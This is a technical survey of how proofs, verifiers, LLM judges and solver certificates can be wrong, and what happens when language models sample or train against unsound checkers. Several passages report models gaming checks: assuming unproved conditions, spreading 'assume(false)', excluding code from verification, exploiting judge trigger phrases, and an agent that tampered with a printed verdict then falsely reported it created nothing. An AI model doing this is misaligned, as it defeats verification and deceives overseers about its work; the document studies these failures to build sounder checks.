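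The checker in such a loop can be a network verifier. In *cersyve*, a group of VNN-COMP problems, the designers merge the safety function, the controller and the equations of motion into one network, and the verifier must prove two inequalities for every state in a bounded region. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* describes nine such control tasks, with two to six numbers in each state. Even a small network can be hard to verify, as in a 2026 group of problems on Lyapunov stability whose network has only 275 parameters. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved 68 of its 80 properties and refuted the other 12. PyRAT and NNV found some counterexamples but proved none of the properties.

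A proof of this kind holds only for the region that the checker searched. For the system x(t+1) = x(t)³, V(x) = x² falls at every step for nonzero x between −0.9 and 0.9, but from x = 2 the state jumps to 8 and then to 512. In systems with several variables, the state can leave the region while V falls. Suppose the checker covered all x and y between −1 and 1, with V = x² + 100y². A step from (0, 1) to (5, 0) lowers V from 100 to 25 but ends at a state that nobody checked. A starting state is safe if its V is at most some level c, where every state with V ≤ c lies inside the region. In this example, c = 1 works.

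The proof also covers only the equations, and the real machine may behave differently. If a steady wind adds 0.1 at every step, the halving system becomes x(t+1) = x(t)/2 + 0.1 and settles at 0.2, not 0. From x = 0.1 it moves to 0.15, so V rises. Engineers can include a range of disturbances in the model and prove the conditions for all of them, but the guarantee still depends on the real disturbances staying within that range.

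Numerical tolerance is a third limit. Suppose a solver ignores violations smaller than 0.000001. In the halving system, V falls by only 0.00000075 at x = 0.001, which the solver can't distinguish from no fall. The tolerance could also hide instability. If a state starts at 1 and grows by a factor of 1.0000002 per step, V rises by about 0.0000004 in the first step. The solver would ignore this rise, yet after ten million steps the state would be more than seven times as large.

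The objection of Szász and colleagues about deployment applies to the learned controller, which runs on real hardware where rounding matters, but usually not to the function V, which doesn't run after the proof is finished. V's weights are exact numbers that define an exact mathematical function, so a proof over the real numbers applies to V itself. The objection applies to V only if the machine also computes V while it operates, for example to decide when to stop.

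### A network as the checker

Many tasks have no formal specification, so people often ask a language model, called a *judge*, whether an answer is correct. A *reward model* similarly scores answers, and its scores are used to train another model. It is a neural network that has usually learned from human ratings.

A verifier answers True after a series of steps that are each supposed to preserve truth. If it is wrong, one of the steps contains a bug, and fixing the bug restores the guarantee for every input it affected. A judge answers True when an answer resembles those its training associated with being correct, so a confident tone or a familiar pattern may be enough. The judge follows no rule that would guarantee the right verdict if implemented correctly, so retraining it on a wrongly accepted answer may lower its error rate but won't make it sound.

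Even a perfect robustness proof wouldn't change this. It could show that small edits to an answer never change the judge's verdict, but that is also true of a judge that accepts every answer.

What a judge can have is a measured error rate. Suppose testers give it 300 wrong answers and it rejects all of them. By the same calculation as for the random tests of Boogie, they can state with 95 per cent confidence that it accepts fewer than 1 per cent of wrong answers. That statement rests on several assumptions:

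- The test answers come from the same source as the answers the judge will see later. A new proposer makes new kinds of mistakes, and one that has learned to please the judge may produce mainly those it misses (see "Sampling and training against a checker").
- The answers are independent. Thirty variations on each of ten mistakes are closer to ten tests than to 300.
- The testers know which answers are wrong.
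- Nobody used the same 300 answers to choose the judge. The best of twenty prompts on a test set will look better than it is.

SobolBox, an unsound but non-neural checker in VNN-COMP, shows how much the labels matter. It samples a network's outputs, searches around the extremes, and reports that a property holds if the outputs it found stay within the limits. Its developer describes these verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound". In 2025 the organisers counted 55 of its 1,494 answers (about 4 per cent) as wrong. With the tolerance of 0.000001, they counted 437 of the same answers (29 per cent) as wrong.

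A low error rate can also be misleading when most candidates are wrong. Imagine a judge that accepts 90 per cent of correct answers and 2 per cent of wrong ones, and gets 10,000 answers to assess:

| Correct answers among the 10,000 | Correct ones accepted | Wrong ones accepted | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,500 | 100 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 180 | 17% |
| 100 | 90 | 198 | 69% |

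The judge is the same in each row, but nearly everything it accepts on easy problems is right, while most of what it accepts on very hard ones is wrong. Everything a sound checker accepts is correct, even if only one candidate in a million is.

Some network verifiers, such as NNV and n2v, also offer statistical guarantees. To get one, they test a network on random inputs and derive a bound that holds with a stated probability for a new input drawn in the same way. This may be the only feasible kind of bound for a very large network. It is useful against random noise but offers little protection against an attacker, who doesn't choose inputs at random. The counterexamples planted in SoundnessBench's networks occupy such small regions that random sampling would almost never hit them, so 99.9 per cent of nearby inputs could be safe for every one of those networks.

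A judge can still be useful in a system that makes guarantees, depending on where it is used. If it discards unpromising candidates before they reach a sound checker, its mistakes only lose some good candidates. If the system instead accepts whatever the judge approves when the checker returns Unknown, the candidates accepted in these cases, which were too hard for the checker, are no more reliable than the judge.

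## Sampling and training against a checker

A language model can generate thousands of candidates for one problem, and a system can run a checker on each and keep the first that passes. If the checker is sound, no wrong candidate will pass, however many are sampled. Each additional sample is another chance for a wrong candidate to pass an unsound checker, and training a model on that checker's verdicts can make wrong candidates that pass increasingly common.

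### Drawing samples until one passes

Like the judge in the previous section, a checker with a low error rate can still accept mostly wrong candidates when few proposals are correct. If it accepts every correct candidate and 1 per cent of the wrong ones, and a share p of the proposals is correct, the share of correct ones among the accepted candidates is

p / (p + 0.01 × (1 − p))

When 10 per cent of proposals are correct, 91.7 per cent of accepted candidates are correct. When only 0.1 per cent of proposals are correct, that share falls to 9.1 per cent, so ten out of eleven accepted candidates are wrong. People mostly use heavy sampling for hard problems, where few proposals are correct.

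Some tasks have no solution, such as proving a false theorem or meeting a contradictory specification. If an unsound checker has a 1 per cent chance of accepting each candidate for such a task, 100 independent tries produce at least one false acceptance with a probability of 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. With 300 tries, the probability is 95 per cent. The accepted candidate doesn't show how many others failed before it, so anyone who reports a result from an unsound checker should also report the number of attempts.

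A sound checker never accepts a candidate for an impossible task, and the first candidate it accepts is correct no matter how many were tried before it. If 0.1 per cent of proposals are correct, the search needs 1,000 tries on average, or 2,000 if the checker returns Unknown on half of the correct ones. Extra samples only add time, and the system needs a limit only so that it eventually stops.

Real checkers are designed to be sound but may have bugs. The experiment of Losavio and colleagues on Boogie could not rule out an error rate as high as about 1 in 220,000. A checker with that error rate would look flawless in ordinary use, but a million independent tries at an impossible goal would have about a 99 per cent chance of producing at least one false acceptance.

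A second checker helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first's. If each accepts 1 per cent of wrong candidates, one wrong candidate in 10,000 passes both, and the share of accepted candidates that are correct in the hardest example rises from 9.1 to 90.9 per cent.

### Weak models and limited tests

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) was the first systematic study of this problem. It tested many researchers' hope that a weak, cheap model could match a strong one if it drew enough samples and a checker picked out the good ones. Stroebl and colleagues used HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python tasks. They accepted programs that passed the original unit tests, then used the much larger test suites of HumanEval+ and MBPP+ to check which of those programs were correct.

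One task is to return the positive numbers in a list. A model's program also converted each number to an integer, so it would turn 2.5 into 2. It passed the original tests, which contained only whole numbers, but failed the larger suite.

The weaker a model was on single attempts, the larger the share of its accepted programs that were wrong. If a weak model's accepted programs are correct less often than a strong model's first attempts, no amount of sampling will let the weak model catch up. This was true of several of the models tested when compared with GPT-4o.

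The share of wrong programs also grew with the number of attempts. That is puzzling at first, since every sample is a fresh draw from the same model. The explanation is that tasks differ in difficulty. The easy ones drop out of the search within a few attempts, and on the hard ones that remain, most proposals are wrong. For the model Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, Stroebl and colleagues put 58 per cent of the tasks in an easy group, where each attempt is correct with a probability of 87 per cent, and the rest in a hard group, where the probability is 13 per cent. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. For 1,000 tasks, these values give the following results:

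| Attempt | Tasks still open | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted | Wrong share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 559 | 110 | 16% |
| 2 | 331 | 85 | 61 | 42% |
| 3 | 184 | 28 | 39 | 58% |
| 4 | 117 | 16 | 25 | 62% |

If the search continues until every task has an accepted program, 716 are correct and 284 are wrong. Whether the extra attempts are worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong program does. If it does as much harm as a correct one does good, the search should stop after the second attempt, because the third adds more wrong programs than correct ones. If it does twice as much harm, one attempt is best. If it does more than about five times as much, it is better not to use the model.

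Experiments with real samples showed the same pattern. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models compared. At lower penalties, the models differed. The share of wrong programs rose steeply with the number of attempts for Llama 3.1 70B but slowly for Code Llama, and Stroebl and colleagues found no clear reason for this difference. Tasks with poor tests caused much of the effect. The models date from 2024 or earlier, but the same arithmetic applies to newer models on tasks that are hard for them.

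Later work looked at more capable kinds of search. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of errors in the checkers used to train language models. One of these studies used SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs with tests for checking whether a patch repairs them. An automated attacker searched for patches that were known to be wrong but still passed the tests. It found one for 18.4 per cent of the sampled tasks on its first attempt, and for 28.5 per cent with further attempts.

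The survey also covers a theoretical result about checkers that give scores. With a large budget, a system can raise the pass mark until very few wrong candidates reach it. The system's final accuracy then depends on how the checker behaves at extremely high pass marks, which small experiments can't reveal.

### When the proposer finds an error

The calculations so far treat each false acceptance as random, but most checkers are deterministic. An error rate of 1 per cent then means that the checker accepts 1 per cent of the wrong candidates in some test collection. That figure is a poor guide to the error rate for a proposer whose later candidates resemble the ones that passed.

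The three front-end errors in Verus, described in "Finding where a checker can be wrong", illustrate this. Ordinary programs don't trigger them, so a test on a million such programs might find no mistakes. But once a proposer has found one of these errors, it can add the same few lines to its answer to every later problem, and all of those answers will pass. AI systems have found errors even in the kernels of proof assistants (see "Relying on the kernel of a proof assistant").

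Errors are much easier to find in language models that act as judges. Gupta and Joshi describe judges that approved an answer that was only a colon. On average, Llama-3-70B accepted single symbols and stock opening phrases with no answer after them 80.6 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o accepted them 14.6 per cent of the time. Testing a judge on sincere answers does not reveal this weakness.

Running the checker again on a wrongly accepted candidate does not help, because it repeats the mistake. When someone finds such an error, every candidate accepted so far must be rechecked with the repaired checker. The old error rate is not enough to estimate how many are affected, because that depends on how often the proposer produced candidates that relied on the error.

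### Passing by assumption

A bad candidate can also pass a checker that has no bugs. Commands such as `assume` let programmers work on one part of a proof at a time, but a model that is free to write them can assume whatever it fails to prove. The checker's verdict of True is then correct for the program with the assumption, but the user wanted a proof without it.

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) reports an industry case in which coding agents wrote and verified security software in SPARK, a subset of Ada with its own verifier. While working on an encryption scheme, an agent could not prove some required conditions, so it assumed them and reported success. Human review caught this, and Philipp added a rule against it to the agent's instructions. The agent stopped making such assumptions but began excluding code from verification in many places. Philipp could not ban exclusions completely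 because some code, such as the part that handles network connections, has to stay outside the verified portion. Limiting them therefore still depends on written instructions and human review.

*AlphaVerus* (Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck, 2024) translates programs from Dafny to Verus and gives the model its accepted translations as examples in the next round. In a test on 100 programs, Aggarwal and colleagues switched off the filters that normally inspect the translations. At first, only one program contained `assume(false)`, which makes the verifier accept every assertion after it. That program passed, and soon the model was using the command in all its programs. Nobody had retrained the model, so the choice of examples was enough to produce this result.

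AlphaVerus normally uses three filters:

- A text search rejects programs that contain any of a short list of commands known to make proofs trivial.
- A comparison model judges whether the translation matches the original program in intent and structure.
- An exploit model tries to satisfy the translated specification with a trivial program, for example one that always returns an empty list. If that program passes, the system discards the translation.

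The text search alone was not enough. With the obvious commands blocked, the model left small gaps in specifications or used rarer commands, such as one that permits endless loops. (The section "Checking that the proved statement is the intended one" covers weakened specifications.) Philipp notes in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* that AutoVerus, another system that writes Verus proofs with a language model, rejected 12 per cent of its proof candidates as unsafe.

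A filter that checks candidates for forbidden commands is itself a checker, and it can be unsound too. Philipp's system keeps a list of all permitted assumptions, with a reason for each, and a tool rejects any program whose assumptions differ from the list. When he planted four hidden bypasses to test the tool, two got through because it read files line by line and skipped some file types. The repaired version caught all four, but he points out that this does not show it would catch the next variant. King and Koutavas let the model write only invariant expressions, which is safer but impossible when the model has to write the whole program.

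The agent's own account cannot replace a filter. In Philipp's system, the agent that tampered with the printed verdict wrote in its final report that it had created nothing.

### Training on accepted programs

A system can also use a checker's verdicts to train the model. The simplest method is *rejection fine-tuning*. The model writes several candidate answers for each problem, the checker discards those it doesn't accept, and further training makes the model more likely to produce answers like the rest.

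The method can run out of problems. *Propose, Solve, Verify*, or PSV, the method of Wilf and colleagues, therefore has a language model write new ones. Each round has four steps:

1. A program-writing model makes ten attempts at every specification in the collection.
2. Verus checks all the attempts.
3. Fine-tuning starts again from the original program-writing model and uses at most one accepted program for each specification.
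4. A problem-writing model receives twelve sample specifications, labelled easy, medium, hard or impossible according to how many attempts passed, and writes new specifications at each of these levels. Verus removes those that are not well formed, which is about half of them.

Wilf and colleagues used a small program-writing model with about three billion parameters. They compared PSV with prompting alone, in the style of AlphaVerus, and with rejection fine-tuning on the original problems. The table gives the percentage of single attempts that Verus accepted:

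| Test problems | Starting problems for training | Prompting only | Rejection fine-tuning | PSV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny2Verus | Dafny2Verus | 24.1 | 34.5 | 65.6 |
| MBPP | Dafny2Verus | 6.5 | 11.0 | 25.3 |
| MBPP | MBPP | 6.5 | 3.8 | 36.8 |
| HumanEval | Dafny2Verus | 7.2 | 11.0 | 16.2 |
| HumanEval | HumanEval | 7.2 | 5.6 | 19.1 |

In three of the rows, the model was trained on the same specifications used in the test, though it never saw human-written solutions. The other two rows are better evidence of general skill, and in them PSV's advantage over rejection fine-tuning is smaller but still clear. The most striking ratio, 36.8 to 3.8, is partly due to a weak baseline. Fine-tuning on the 78 MBPP problems alone did worse than prompting, probably because there were so few of them.

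More problems helped in most cases. With 32,000 new specifications per round, the result on Dafny2Verus rose to 74.3 per cent. Spreading the work over several rounds also helped, since later rounds could adapt to what the model had learned. A thousand new specifications gave 21.0 per cent in a single round and 42.3 per cent over five. On HumanEval, however, a model trained on Dafny2Verus gained nothing from the extra specifications.

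To measure what the checker contributed, Wilf and colleagues trained another model on all its attempts, whether or not Verus had accepted them. Single-attempt success fell from 65.6 to 31.8 per cent on Dafny2Verus and from 25.3 to 11.3 per cent on MBPP. Those figures are close to those from rejection fine-tuning without any new problems, so the additional problems helped little when the answers were not checked. The experiment compares Verus only with no checker, so it does not show how much worse a good but unsound test suite would have done.

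Wilf and colleagues describe the training signal from Verus as "non-exploitable". Given what happened with AlphaVerus, this can be true only if something prevents candidates from assuming what they are supposed to prove.

### Correct examples that teach little

A model may learn little from its training examples even if they are all correct. Wei and colleagues used GPT-4o to write new C programs with loops, ran UAutomizer on them, and collected the loop invariants from its proofs. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on the data from 3,589 programs raised the number of correct invariants it proposed for Quokka's 866 test tasks from 419 to 431, a gain of about 3 per cent.

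Pinto and colleagues blame the form of the invariants. UAutomizer's output is correct but can be extremely long, and one of their examples has 3,084 characters and joins 75 conditions. They found that fine-tuning on such raw output can even make a model worse. Their method, WONDA, first removes redundant brackets, type conversions and conditions that are always true. A language model then rewrites the invariant in several shorter ways. Because the rewriting may introduce errors, a verifier checks the new versions before they enter the training set.

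Fine-tuning on the rewritten invariants nearly doubled the share of correct proposals for two small Qwen3 models and tripled it for Llama-3.1-8B. The smallest Qwen3 model, with 4 billion parameters, matched a general model with 120 billion on total verification time. Both the raw and the rewritten invariants had passed a sound checker, so correctness can't explain the difference. The rewritten ones were shorter, and Pinto and colleagues had also selected them for speeding up proofs.

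### When the checker rejects correct answers

Rejection fine-tuning learns only from accepted candidates. *Reinforcement learning* also uses the rejected ones, and makes the model less likely to produce them again. In a common version, the model answers the same question several times, each answer earns a reward of 1 or 0 from the checker, and the training algorithm computes for each answer

(reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

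A positive result strengthens the answer, and a negative one weakens it.

Wilf and colleagues avoided this because Verus is incomplete. Suppose four of ten programs are correct, but three of those four lack the invariants Verus needs, so it accepts only one. The average reward is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.3. The accepted program scores +3 and the other nine score −0.33 each, so the three correct programs that Verus could not prove receive the same penalty as the six wrong ones.

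The penalty is a mistake if the goal is to write correct programs, because it pushes the model away from good work. But if the goal is to write programs that Verus accepts, missing invariants are a real fault, and the penalty may teach the model to supply them. Wilf and colleagues leave reinforcement learning for future work, so they have no results on either effect.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, provide some evidence from a simpler task. They trained models to add and subtract decimal numbers and deliberately added errors to an otherwise perfect checker. In one experiment, the checker rejected correct answers that used one mathematical notation. The models first stopped using that notation and then learned the arithmetic. They reached about the same accuracy as with the perfect checker, but later. They could adapt because another notation was available.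 A model can't adapt this way if the checker rejects every correct answer to a question.

In practice, false rejections can also cause a lasting loss in performance. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit of 226,000 answers that rule-based checkers had rejected. Of these, 38.5 per cent were correct, and most of the correct ones differed from the reference answer only in language, formatting or notation. In a training experiment from the same work, repairing such rejections raised the final score from 51.8 to 54.5.

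False rejections also tend to occur on the problems a model could learn most from. One checker in the survey rejected 49 per cent of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6 per cent of those to the easiest quarter. If a checker rejects every answer to a hard question, all the rewards in the group are equal and the model learns nothing from the question. The model can't learn from it through rejection fine-tuning either, because there is no accepted answer to train on.

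### When the checker rewards wrong answers

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses random errors of both kinds with a single number. Let t be the chance that the checker accepts a correct answer and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one, and let

J = t − f

If a share p of the answers is correct, the average reward is pt + (1 − p)f. Before division by the standard deviation, a correct answer therefore scores (1 − p)J on average, and a wrong one scores −pJ. When J is positive, training favours correct answers, and the checker's errors mainly slow learning. When J is 0, the model learns nothing useful, and when J is negative, training favours wrong answers. For example, a checker that accepts 60 per cent of correct answers and 70 per cent of wrong ones has J = 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1, so more training makes the model worse.

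For a sound checker, f is 0, so J equals t and is positive as long as the checker accepts some correct answers. Random Unknown verdicts can slow training against a sound checker but can't reverse it. With an unsound checker, false rejections and false acceptances are not equally harmful, even at the same J. In code-writing experiments at J = 0.3, the final score was 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8 without errors.

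Models can tolerate a lot of random error in their rewards. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers reversed the rewards for 40 per cent of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8 to 72.0 per cent on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9 per cent when the rewards were correct. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30 per cent of the rewards were wrong, even though J was still positive, so the formula does not fully account for the effect of wrong rewards.

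The more serious problem is that real checkers' errors are seldom random. Egashira and colleagues made their checker accept any answer that contained a chosen word, and the results depended heavily on the word:

| Checker's behaviour | Final accuracy | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 85.6% | To work out the sum |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | To begin with "Certainly" and then mostly work out the sum |
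| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | To write what looks like computer code, followed by an invented result |

An answer can contain "Certainly" and still have correct arithmetic, but once every answer contained the word, all rewards were equal and progress stopped. The word "python" came with a style of answering that led to wrong results, and training reinforced both. A checker that accepted near misses also stopped progress, because within about 50 training steps nearly every wrong answer was close enough to pass.

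The checker's initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. A model could collapse even when almost none of its early answers triggered the error. The damage grew with how often the model used the trigger before training and how much extra reward the trigger earned. When the checker rewarded a trigger word only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it.

Similar failures happen with checkers that nobody has tampered with. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, a language model judged the answers, and certain opening phrases easily swayed its verdicts. By the end of training, 94 per cent of the trained model's outputs consisted of "Thought Process:". In another study, five of ten training runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

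Some unsound checkers do less harm than this. Training a model with MBPP's weak original tests inflated its training score by 8.4 points, but its accuracy on new problems differed by only 0.2 points from that of a model trained with better tests. The gaps in the original tests may have been too scattered for the model to exploit consistently.

### What the trained model does not inherit

A sound checker's guarantee does not extend to a model that learns from it. A True verdict from Verus applies to one program and one specification. Training on thousands of such programs changes the probabilities of the model's outputs, but no theorem connects those probabilities to the correctness of its next program. After PSV, about a third of single attempts still failed on Dafny2Verus, even though the model had trained on its specifications, and four fifths failed on HumanEval.

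Each new output therefore needs its own check, however good the model's record is. Wei et al. and Pinto et al. both run every invariant from their fine-tuned models through the correctness and sufficiency checks, just as they do for untrained models. A verified program also needs a new check after a model makes even a small improvement to it, because the old verdict does not cover the new version.

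Training can also make earlier tests of the checker out of date. Gupta and Joshi report that a checker working without reference answers rejected 68 per cent of the wrong answers from a weak model but only 17 per cent of those from a stronger one, whose mistakes were harder to spot. Anyone who relies on a measured error rate should measure it again on the trained model's output, looking most closely at the answers that passed.

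## Asking the solver for a certificate

A bug in a solver can lead a system to certify an incorrect program only if the system accepts the solver's answer without checking it. The system can instead require a *certificate*, which records the reasons for the verdict in a form that a second, simpler program can check. If the solver's verdict is wrong, no certificate for it will pass a correct checker, and the system returns Unknown.

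Half of a solver's answers already come with a certificate. Suppose x and y can each be true or false, and three conditions must hold:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y

A solver answers "satisfiable" and reports that x and y are both true, which anyone can confirm by substitution. Now add a fourth condition:

4. not x or not y

The answer changes to "unsatisfiable", and the solver has no values to report because none work. A person can confirm this for two variables by trying all four combinations, but 300 variables have about 2 × 10^90 combinations, which is too many to try. The solver therefore needs to give a written proof of "unsatisfiable", the answer on which a verifier's True depends.

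*Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan, 1989), which predates modern solvers, proposed testing a program's output on each input instead of proving the whole program correct. *An Introduction to Certifying Algorithms* (Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues, 2011) defines a *certifying algorithm* as one that produces, with each output, a certificate that this output is correct. The certificate makes the output easier to test.

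*Certifying Algorithms* gives the example of deciding whether the points of a network can be coloured red and blue so that no line joins two points of the same colour. An ordinary program prints only yes or no. A certifying program also prints the colouring if the answer is yes, or a closed loop with an odd number of points if it is no. Colours would have to alternate around the loop, which is impossible with an odd number of points, so the loop proves that no such colouring exists.

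In the 1990s, *proof-carrying code* extended the idea to programs from untrusted suppliers. The supplier sends a proof that the program obeys the receiver's safety rules, and the receiver checks the proof before running the program. *ProofSketcher* (2026), which pairs a language model with a small proof checker, cites this as an early way to safely accept work from an untrusted producer.

### A proof that needs no search

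The four conditions above are *clauses*, lists of alternatives of which at least one must hold. Each alternative, such as "x" or "not y", is a *literal*. A *SAT solver* handles formulas made only of clauses like these, and most SMT solvers contain one. This is a complete proof in the LRAT format that the four clauses have no solution:

```
5  1 0  1 2 0
6  0  5 3 4 0
```

In the file, 1 stands for x, 2 stands for y, and a 0 ends each list. The first line adds clause 5, which contains only x, and lists clauses 1 and 2 as the reason. The second adds clause 6, which has no literals, and lists clauses 5, 3 and 4. These lists of reasons are called *hints*.

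To check the first line, the checker assumes the new clause is false, which makes x false. Clause 1 then forces y to be true. Clause 2 is "x or not y", and both parts are now false. This contradiction shows that x must be true.

The second line is the empty clause, so the checker has nothing to suppose. Clause 5 makes x true, clause 3 then makes y true, and clause 4 fails, so the checker accepts the line. Every accepted clause follows from the earlier ones, so any solution to the original four clauses would also have to satisfy the empty clause. No values can do that, so the original four clauses have no solution.

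The rule that the checker applies to each line is short enough to write out:

```
check(new_clause, hint):
    set every literal of new_clause to false
    for each clause named in hint, in order:
        rest = its literals that are not false
        if rest is empty:        return accept
        if rest has one literal: set it to true
        else:                    return reject
    return reject
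```

The checker never has to search for a useful clause, because the hint gives the next one. If a faulty solver gave clauses 1 and 3 as the hint for the first line, clause 1 would make y true, but clause 3 would still have two literals that are not false, so the checker would reject the proof.

Many solvers write their proofs in DRAT, an older format without hints. *The DRAT format and DRAT-trim checker* (Heule, 2016) lists ease of writing among the format's design goals, so that many solvers would support it. But without hints, the checker may have to work through thousands of clauses to confirm one step. *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (Cruz-Filipe, Heule and colleagues, 2016) therefore introduced LRAT, which includes hints. An untrusted program, DRAT-trim, reads the solver's proof and finds the hints, and a small checker then verifies the result.

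Cruz-Filipe and colleagues built two such checkers and proved both correct, one with the proof assistant Coq (now Rocq) and one with ACL2. By the Coq theorem, if the checker accepts, the formula is unsatisfiable, whatever certificate the checker was given. Errors in the solver or in DRAT-trim therefore cannot lead to a wrong acceptance. The soundness proof for Lemur likewise holds for any proposer. On a proof that adds 68,667 clauses, the ACL2 checker took less than 9 seconds and the Coq checker took about 8.5 minutes.

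LRAT also permits *RAT* steps, which can remove solutions but can't make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. For instance, if the only clause is "x or y", a proof may add the clause "x". This removes the solution with x false and y true, but keeps those with x true. Modern SAT solvers use techniques that require RAT steps.

### What SMT certificates must add

An SMT solver also reasons about numbers, functions and statements that begin "for every". Its certificate has to justify each fact that it takes from these areas, called a *theory lemma*. In the first section, a solver had to show that no x and y satisfy 5x + 3y = 300, y ≤ 0 and x ≤ y. A certificate for this needs just three multipliers, 5, 8 and 1:

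- 5 times x ≤ y gives 5x ≤ 5y.
- 8 times y ≤ 0 gives 8y ≤ 0.
- 1 times the equation gives 300 = 5x + 3y.

Adding the left sides and the right sides gives 5x + 8y + 300 ≤ 5x + 8y, or 300 ≤ 0. The solver may have searched a long time for the multipliers, but the checker only multiplies and adds.

If the solver applied a "for every i" statement to a particular value, the certificate must also name that value. If the solver simplified the formula before the search began, the certificate must justify every simplification. The number of rules grows quickly. *Lean-SMT* (2025), which replays proofs from the solver cvc5 in the proof assistant Lean, counts over 662 rules in cvc5's format and supports about 200 of them.

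Many checkers for SMT proofs are also unverified. *PICID* (2025), a verifier for neural networks, writes its proofs in Alethe, a common SMT format, and relies on the checker Carcara. Nobody has proved Carcara correct, though its code is much smaller than PICID's and it uses exact arithmetic, which avoids the rounding errors that affect many network verifiers.

Sundance (Shah, Jones and colleagues, 2026), the new solver mentioned in "Finding where a checker can be wrong", takes a simpler route. It records each theory lemma as an extra clause, labelled with the theory it came from. A SAT proof checker checks the purely logical steps, and a separate tool checks each lemma. That tool can call another SMT solver to confirm a lemma. Confirming a lemma is easier than solving the original problem, but the second solver then becomes part of the trusted base.

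Proof rules that are safe for SAT can be unsafe for SMT. For example, n = 6 satisfies the single clause "n < n or n > 5". Propositional logic treats "n < n" as an ordinary literal, so a RAT step may add it as a separate clause. But no number is less than itself, so the formula becomes unsatisfiable. Philipp therefore bans RAT steps from the SMT certificates in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*.

When one certificate relies on the result of another, the link between them needs a proof as well. *Composing SAT and Algebraic Certificates in Lean for End-to-End Circuit Verification* (2026) deals with multiplier circuits, where a SAT solver supplies facts for an algebraic proof. Both certificates could be valid even if the algebraic proof assumed something slightly different from what the SAT solver had shown. The method therefore also proves in Lean that the assumption matches the SAT solver's result,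 which gives a single theorem about the circuit in the input file.

### Witnesses for program invariants

The certificates so far concern single formulas. For whole programs, the competition SV-COMP uses *verification witnesses*, which Beyer (2025) presents in *Certifying Software Verification* as an application of certifying algorithms. A True answer comes with a correctness witness, described earlier, and a False answer comes with a *violation witness*, which describes a run that breaks the property (*Circuit-Based Program Verification*, 2026). A second tool, the *validator*, then tries to confirm the verdict.

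For the program with x and y, the correctness witness could consist of the equation 5x + 3y = 300 and the loop's position. A validator treats this witness much as Lemur or Quokka treats a language model's proposal. According to *Software Verification with CPAchecker 3.0* (2024), CPAchecker's validator takes the invariants as candidates, checks them, and uses them in a proof by induction.

These witnesses are much weaker than an LRAT proof. *Validating Concurrent Correctness Witnesses with Ghosts by Thread-Modular Abstract Interpretation (Extended Version)* (Schwarz, Ang and Mathur, 2026) calls a witness valid if the program has the property and every invariant in the witness is true. The invariants need not prove the property, so an empty witness is valid for every correct program. The definition is deliberately permissive because the format accepts only invariants written as C expressions,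 and C cannot express "every element of the array so far is at most m". The validator has to reconstruct whatever is missing, so it is a full verifier with a large trusted base.

A validator must also stay sound when the witness is wrong. Witnesses for multithreaded programs can include *ghost variables*, which exist only for the proof and may record, for example, how far each thread has progressed. The validator of Schwarz and colleagues uses a ghost variable to guide the analysis only after checking that it tracks what it appears to track.

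Richer witness formats would leave the validator less to reconstruct. *Correctness Witnesses with Function Contracts* (2025) adds statements of what each function requires and guarantees. *SV-LIB 1.0* (2025) aims to make validation inherently simpler than verification by including invariants that support their own proof and, for programs that must terminate, a quantity that shrinks with every loop iteration. In 2026 the SV-COMP organisers cut the time for validating a correctness witness from 15 minutes to 5, to encourage witnesses that are much easier to check than the original task is to verify. From 2027, the competition will require validation for witnesses about termination and for some about multi-threaded programs.

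Most True answers that need confirmation already get it. Beyer and Strejček report that UAutomizer earned points for 11,686 True answers in 2026, while another 167 were correct, but no validator confirmed the required witness. The best validator overall handled 74,061 of 105,754 correctness witnesses correctly and wrongly confirmed 11. The true number of wrong confirmations may be higher, because the organisers decide the expected result for most witnesses by a vote among the validators, and an error shared by most of them would be counted as correct.

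### When the certificate checker is wrong

Replacing trust in a solver with trust in a certificate checker helps only if the checker is sound. Philipp found three widely used programs that accepted "proofs" that satisfiable formulas had no solution:

- lrat-check, which comes with drat-trim, accepted an empty clause whose hints led to no contradiction, or that had no hints at all. In the pseudocode above, this amounts to ending with "accept" instead of "reject".
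- lrat-trim accepted a proof that used the clause "x or not x" as if it forced x to have a particular value. That clause is always true, so it forces nothing.
- drat-trim read a number with a leading zero in base eight. It therefore took variable 010 for variable 8, and saw a contradiction between two clauses about different variables.

None of the three checkers is formally verified, and Philipp's verified checkers rejected all of these proofs. The lrat-check error was already known, and a fix had been proposed but not adopted. The maintainer of lrat-trim confirmed that the last release had the error but the development version did not. A solver would rarely write such a proof by accident. The danger is greater if a language model can write or alter the certificates, since it could reuse one faulty proof for any number of false claims.

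Testing a certificate checker on valid certificates won't reveal these errors, because an unsound checker accepts valid certificates too. *Lie to Me* (Watzinger, Wüstholz and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this for tools that produce zero-knowledge proofs. Watzinger and colleagues run a program on two inputs that lead to different outputs and record the values in each run as a "witness". They then splice the two witnesses so that the first input appears with the second output. The program is deterministic, so the spliced witness must be false.

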